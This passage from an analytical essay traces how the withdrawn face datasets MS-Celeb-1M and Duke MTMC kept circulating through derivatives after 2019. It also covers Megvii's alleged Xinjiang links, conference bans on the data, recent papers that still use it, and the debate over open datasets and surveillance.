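On 2 May, Human Rights Watch made a more damaging accusation that turned out to be wrong. It published a study of a mobile app that police in Xinjiang use to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a mass surveillance system. With a security firm's help, it had reverse engineered the app and found Face++ code, and it reported that the app used Face++ to check people's faces against their identity photographs. Megvii had already denied any relationship with the platform. On 27 May it added that its access logs showed no active use of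 the Face++ account in the app.

Human Rights Watch then re-examined the code and found that it did not work. Its *Corrections* states that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app it examined, and that the organisation no longer singles out the company in its recommendations. Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* reported in June that Human Rights Watch stood by the rest of the study. Readers of MegaPixels can make a similar mistake, because Human Rights Watch had found code that was in the app but wrongly assumed that somebody was using it.

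The correction removed only one piece of evidence about Megvii and Xinjiang. In October 2019 the US government put the company on its Entity List, which restricts the export of American technology to listed organisations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), Megvii and seven other companies were enabling abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The notice does not mention the datasets. Megvii told Elegant (2019), in *3 of China's Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.'s Latest Blacklist*, that there were "no grounds" for the decision. It said that projects in Xinjiang had brought in about 1% of its revenue in 2018 and nothing in the first half of 2019, but did not say whom the projects were for.

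*Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), by the surveillance research firm IPVM, described a confidential test report from January 2018 that the firm had found on Huawei's public website. Huawei had tested Megvii's face recognition software on its own equipment and recorded that the software passed on a list of basic functions, including a "Uyghur alert". Huawei said this was only a test and that nobody had used the system in the real world. Megvii replied that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and would not discuss the document on the record. IPVM also found Megvii patents that referred to detecting Uyghurs, and Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported that Megvii promised to withdraw one of the filings.

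Megvii's denial seems inconsistent with the test report and with the race estimates that Face++ offered customers that same year. But IPVM's account of the test does not connect the alert with either American dataset. Neither dataset labelled people as Uyghur, and developers would need pictures with that label to build such an alert. They could still have started from a network trained on other faces.

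Megvii's published replies concern Xinjiang, the police and its patents. The Financial Times report of 6 June, Roberts's article and The Chronicle's report all name Megvii as a user of the American datasets, but none includes a comment from the company about them or mentions a request for one.

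## What happened to the data after withdrawal, and the dispute over open datasets

Microsoft and Duke stopped officially distributing their datasets in 2019, but could not delete copies others already had. MS-Celeb-1M was back online within weeks. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* reports that it appeared in June on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data, where the Chinese AI company Hyper.ai supplied most of the files. By 10 June, users had downloaded it 44 times.

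That October, a face recognition contest at ICCV, a major computer vision conference, used the data again. The organisers, from Imperial College London and a Chinese group called InsightFace, offered entrants a 25-gigabyte download of faces from Microsoft's dataset, and Huawei put up a $5,000 prize. Harvey also found a November 2019 paper in which Microsoft's own researchers trained on MS-Celeb-1M and called it "publicly available". The researchers posted a smaller version of the dataset online.

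### How derivatives kept the data in use

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan of Princeton measured how much researchers continued to use the data. They listed the known derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M, Duke MTMC and LFW (the set of news photographs from Amherst) and collected the papers that cited any of them. Peng then read a sample of 946 papers and recorded whether each used the data and, if so, which version. The sample included 276 papers for MS-Celeb-1M and 275 for Duke MTMC, about 20% of the total for each.

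| Found by Peng and colleagues | MS-Celeb-1M | Duke MTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files still online | Yes, in two archives | None found |
| Derivatives still online with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering trained models | 20 | 0 |
| Uses in sampled papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 |

Multiplying by five gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of Duke MTMC in 2020. Peng and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because they kept finding derivatives that were not on their list. But some papers published in 2020 may report experiments from before the withdrawal.

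Duke's withdrawal was the more successful of the two, since the researchers could not find the original video anywhere. Yet the Duke data had more uses in the 2020 sample. Most people using it no longer needed the video, because they worked on re-identification and DukeMTMC-reID already contained the cropped pedestrians. In an earlier count, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found 135 papers that had used Duke data since the withdrawal, at least 116 of them through a derivative.

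Derivatives are also easy to make. Once Duke's annotators had marked the people in the video, a program could automatically crop an image of each person. Other groups made further versions from these crops, such as sets of partly hidden pedestrians. Five derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M removed wrong labels that Microsoft had left in, so many researchers had reason to prefer them to the original even before 2019.

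Neither creator clearly told researchers to stop using the data. By 2021, Microsoft's site for the dataset contained only filler text and Duke's address returned an error. Tomasi's apology had appeared in a student newspaper, which researchers abroad were unlikely to read.

### Licences and trained models

People can also use a dataset indirectly, by downloading a model trained on it. Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three kept Microsoft's limit to non-commercial research, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. A company that trained a product on Microsoft's images would clearly have broken the terms, but it is much less clear whether the terms covered a company that got much the same benefit by downloading one of these models.

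Peng and colleagues looked at 14 online discussions about models trained on non-commercial data to find out what developers did in practice. One participant wrote that nearly everyone assumed the restrictions did not carry over to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". The researchers call this evidence anecdotal. It makes commercial use of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M likely but does not identify a product.

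They found no clear evidence that Duke MTMC had been used commercially, and no models trained on it that were still available. Megvii's *SCPNet* group had promised in 2018 to release a network trained partly on Duke images, so either that network was no longer online or they missed it.

The Princeton researchers identify Duke's licence as a Creative Commons licence that let anyone copy and adapt the footage for non-commercial purposes, with credit. It therefore permitted derivatives such as DukeMTMC-reID, and would also have permitted much police or military research, which is not commercial. Microsoft's licence prohibited passing on the dataset or its derivatives, so the contest download and the torrent apparently broke it, unless Microsoft had given permission.

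### Conference rules

Conferences could refuse to publish results based on the data, a power Microsoft and Duke lacked. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, used that power in 2020. According to NeurIPS's review of *Self-paced Contrastive Learning with Hybrid Memory for Domain Adaptive Object Re-ID* (2020), a reviewer noticed that the paper relied on Duke MTMC a year after its withdrawal. An ethics panel advised against allowing the dataset in any accepted paper. The researchers replied that they needed it for comparison because papers at CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, had used it that year.

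NeurIPS accepted the paper on the condition that the researchers remove every Duke result, state that the dataset should no longer be used, and reproduce their findings on other data. It set the same conditions in its review of *The Dilemma of TriHard Loss and an Element-Weighted TriHard Loss* (2020). Both groups met them.

Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should now use withdrawn datasets only to audit or criticise them. For 2026, CVPR and ECCV, the main European computer vision conference, name DukeMTMC-reID as a dataset authors should not use. But CVPR's questions page gives a more lenient answer, which also covers MS-Celeb-1M. Authors may use a withdrawn dataset if they believe a fair comparison is impossible without it and explain why in detail. Reviewers may not demand such a comparison. That last rule is probably the most useful, because it removes an incentive for honest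 researchers to keep using the data.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

The rules apply only at the conferences that adopt them, and researchers elsewhere still use the Duke pictures. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Zhou and Chen, November 2026) tests a new training rule on DukeMTMC-reID and calls the dataset "widely used", as does *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026). *DPM++* (2026) reports ranking the right person first for 91.4% of the Duke test pictures, compared with 84.8% for Megvii's *SCPNet* in 2018.

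*ALADIN* (2026) explicitly gives comparison with earlier work as one reason for this. Another reason is that people have labelled the pictures. *What really matters for person re-identification?* (2025) examines how far attributes of a person's appearance help a network, and it uses the Duke data because only that dataset and Market-1501 had suitable labels.

Some researchers who know about the problem have looked for a compromise. *AIDA-ReID* (2026) limits the Duke pictures to "academic research", which was already their main use before 2019. *From Calibration to Refinement* (2026) describes the dataset as "not public", though the group evidently had a copy. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) uses six test sets, three of which come from the Duke footage. The researchers mention the privacy concerns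 and promise not to release the related code or trained models. Withholding these limits reuse, but later groups can still use the published Duke results as a benchmark.

These examples show that use continues, but not how common it is. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) notes that Duke retracted the data and that "some works continue to use it", but still uses it as one of two datasets for comparing methods. Other papers leave out the Duke data. *ANFI* (2026), for example, uses Market-1501, CUHK03 and MSMT17 as its standard re-identification datasets.

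MS-Celeb-1M has persisted in a similar way. For *FunFace* (2026), Babnik, Boutros and colleagues trained face recognition networks on two of its derivatives, MS1MV2 and MS1MV3, which contain 5.8 and 5.1 million images. They cite the ICCV contest as a source for MS1MV3, so a dataset that the contest's organisers distributed after Microsoft's withdrawal was still in use more than six years later. In their ethics statement, they say that Microsoft has withdrawn the original and that they used the derivatives only for fair comparison. They will not redistribute the images but promise to release their trained models.

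The group tested its networks on SurvFace, a collection of low-quality face images from surveillance cameras. According to Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset*, SurvFace includes people from the Duke footage. If he is right, *FunFace* depends on both withdrawn datasets, though its ethics statement mentions only Microsoft's.

With 10% false matches allowed, the new method recognised 34.4% of the genuine SurvFace pairs when trained on MS1MV2 and 32.7% when trained on MS1MV3. It reached 46.4% when trained on WebFace4M, which has fewer images but more than twice as many people. So by 2026, Microsoft's faces were useful mainly because earlier researchers had used them. But WebFace4M is also a collection of faces from the web, so switching to it does not solve the problem of consent.

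*A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* (2025) cites the Duke withdrawal as a sign of how hard it has become to collect images of real pedestrians, and generates synthetic images from written descriptions instead. Earlier groups had used computer-rendered characters, 8,000 of them in one dataset. According to the paper, training on synthetic images "fundamentally eliminates" the privacy problems of training on real ones. That may be true for the people who would otherwise have been in the training set, but it does not help the people whom a finished system tracks, since a network trained on synthetic pedestrians can still follow real ones.

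### Should researchers share such data openly?

The dispute over open datasets is partly about consent and partly about surveillance. Speaking to Murgia in 2019, Dave Maass, an investigator at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, wondered whether making a dataset to train surveillance technology was itself surveillance. He also complained that everyone got the faces free, without having to pay for consent or hire models. Harvey argues that the Duke students will remain in every downloaded copy and so keep contributing to what he calls a "global supply chain" for surveillance.

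Maass's comparison fits the Duke project better than Microsoft's, because the Duke group filmed people going about their day. But the group was not trying to find or stop anyone. A student in the footage did lose privacy, though that is a much smaller harm than being tracked and detained by the police.

Some researchers replied that closing the datasets would leave the best data, and therefore the best face recognition, to companies such as Google and Facebook. Karl Ricanek of the University of North Carolina Wilmington, who has built two public face datasets, told Murgia that these companies worried him more than governments did. He argued that the companies knew more about citizens than governments did, and that the public could not influence the companies' leaders.

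Ricanek is right that large companies would lose least from the withdrawal of open datasets. Megvii's researchers got better results from their private photographs than from Microsoft's, while a university laboratory might have had no substitute. But releasing datasets openly did not remove the companies' advantage, because they could add the public data to their own. And many people, particularly in Xinjiang, have more to fear from a government than from Facebook.

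Researchers also pointed to uses outside surveillance, such as checking faces for signs of dementia or detecting drowsy drivers. These are good reasons to collect some face data, but a weak defence of these two datasets, because Microsoft's labels identified people and Duke's recorded who was where. Researchers studying dementia would need pictures of patients, whom they could ask for permission.

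Facebook defended sharing on more general grounds. Its researchers had made a dataset of more than 37,000 pictures of about 2,000 people, including children, from personal albums on Flickr. China's National University of Defense Technology later used the dataset in work on video surveillance. A spokesperson told Murgia that Facebook had never collaborated with the Chinese government on face recognition, and that scientists could share what they learned "while also working to prevent abuse". Murgia does not report how Facebook would prevent abuse, and the company could have done little once the military university had the pictures.

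Several companies had treated Creative Commons licences as a substitute for the consent of the people pictured. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, rejected this in March 2019. He wrote that the licences were designed to remove copyright restrictions and that copyright was "not a good tool to protect individual privacy". He thought public policy should deal with surveillance. The Duke dataset supports his point, because its creators used a Creative Commons licence to set limits on researchers, and those limits did not address surveillance.

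There is also a case for keeping withdrawn data available to critics. Peng and colleagues quote the researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who argue that people need to be able to study datasets that shaped systems in everyday use. Harvey could count the journalists in MS-Celeb-1M only because he could search its files. The NeurIPS code's exception for audits protects this kind of work.

### China and the rest of the field

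Much of the press coverage in 2019 focused on China, but *Duke MTMC Dataset* also contains evidence of links to Western police and military bodies. One user, Vision Semantics, had worked with Britain's Ministry of Defence. SeeQuestor, a supplier to Scotland Yard and the police in Queensland, helped pay for SurvFace. Harvey also found that the Duke group published a follow-up paper in 2017 on tracking groups of people for "surveillance and security applications".

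So it would be wrong to suggest that Chinese companies diverted harmless American research to a purpose its creators never imagined. The focus on China is easier to defend by pointing to what the customers did. Police in Xinjiang used surveillance in a campaign of mass detention, and a company that supplies them deserves more scrutiny than one that sells cameras to shops. But this is a reason to examine Megvii's sales, and we can learn little about those from where a research group is based.

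A much larger study also suggests that computer vision research as a whole is linked to surveillance. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, a 2023 preprint of a study that Nature published in 2025, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues collected more than 19,000 papers from the leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list associated with surveillance. Among papers cited in any patent, the share cited in a surveillance patent rose from 50% for papers from the 1990s to 79% for papers from the 2010s, and the number cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold.

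Kalluri and colleagues also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. They judged that 90% described ways of extracting data about people, a broad category that includes pictures of offices and streets. Of all the documents, 68% dealt specifically with human bodies or body parts, such as faces, and only 1% were solely about something other than people. The researchers conclude that surveillance is a norm across the field and not the work of a few rogue institutions. For most institutions and countries whose papers had led to patents, most of those papers had led to surveillance patents.

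The method probably overstates the connection somewhat. A single mention of surveillance is enough for it to count a patent, and a patent lawyer may list surveillance among a dozen possible uses. Patents also cite papers as background, and many patented inventions never go on sale.

The study contains very little about MS-Celeb-1M or Duke MTMC because it links papers to patents and does not trace datasets to products. The papers that introduced the two datasets are not in the collection, because they appeared at ECCV and its workshops. Later papers that used the data may be included, but a patent citing one of them could be drawing on its method rather than the images.

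### Managing a dataset after its release

Peng and colleagues argue that people who release a dataset should keep looking after it, which they call stewarding. They recommend that a licence state whether it covers trained models, and that it stay online if the data comes down. A withdrawal should come with an explicit notice, posted wherever derivatives are available. For riskier data, the creators should decide on each request for access and require permission for new derivatives, except types they have approved in advance.

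They ask conferences to require authors to name their datasets, justify the choice and check whether the datasets have been withdrawn. They also suggest that researchers submit plans for a dataset before collecting it, so that reviewers can raise objections. In Duke's case, a reviewer might have asked why a study approved for an indoor space was filming outdoors.

Better record-keeping would make these rules easier to enforce. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues examined had a permanent identifier like those journals give to articles. In 42 of 446 cases, they could not work out which dataset a paper had used.

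Some dataset creators objected that their work already earned little recognition and that extra duties would discourage people from doing it. The Princeton researchers accept that the duties would be a real burden and propose that conferences reward dataset work more, for example with a separate track. The duties might be excessive for pictures of birds, but they seem reasonable for data about thousands of identifiable people.

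Adam Greenfield, the writer who found himself in Microsoft's collection, was more pessimistic. He told Murgia that control over a dataset "leaks", whether through hacking, a company takeover or a change of government, and that creators could not keep their data from a determined state. He is probably right about states, but stewardship would work better on the ordinary researchers behind most of the published uses, because they have careers to protect and need their papers to pass review.

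It would have less effect on companies that never publish. Peng and colleagues' proposals do not cover malicious users or uses outside research. They suggest that governments may need to get companies to disclose the datasets and models behind the systems they deploy.
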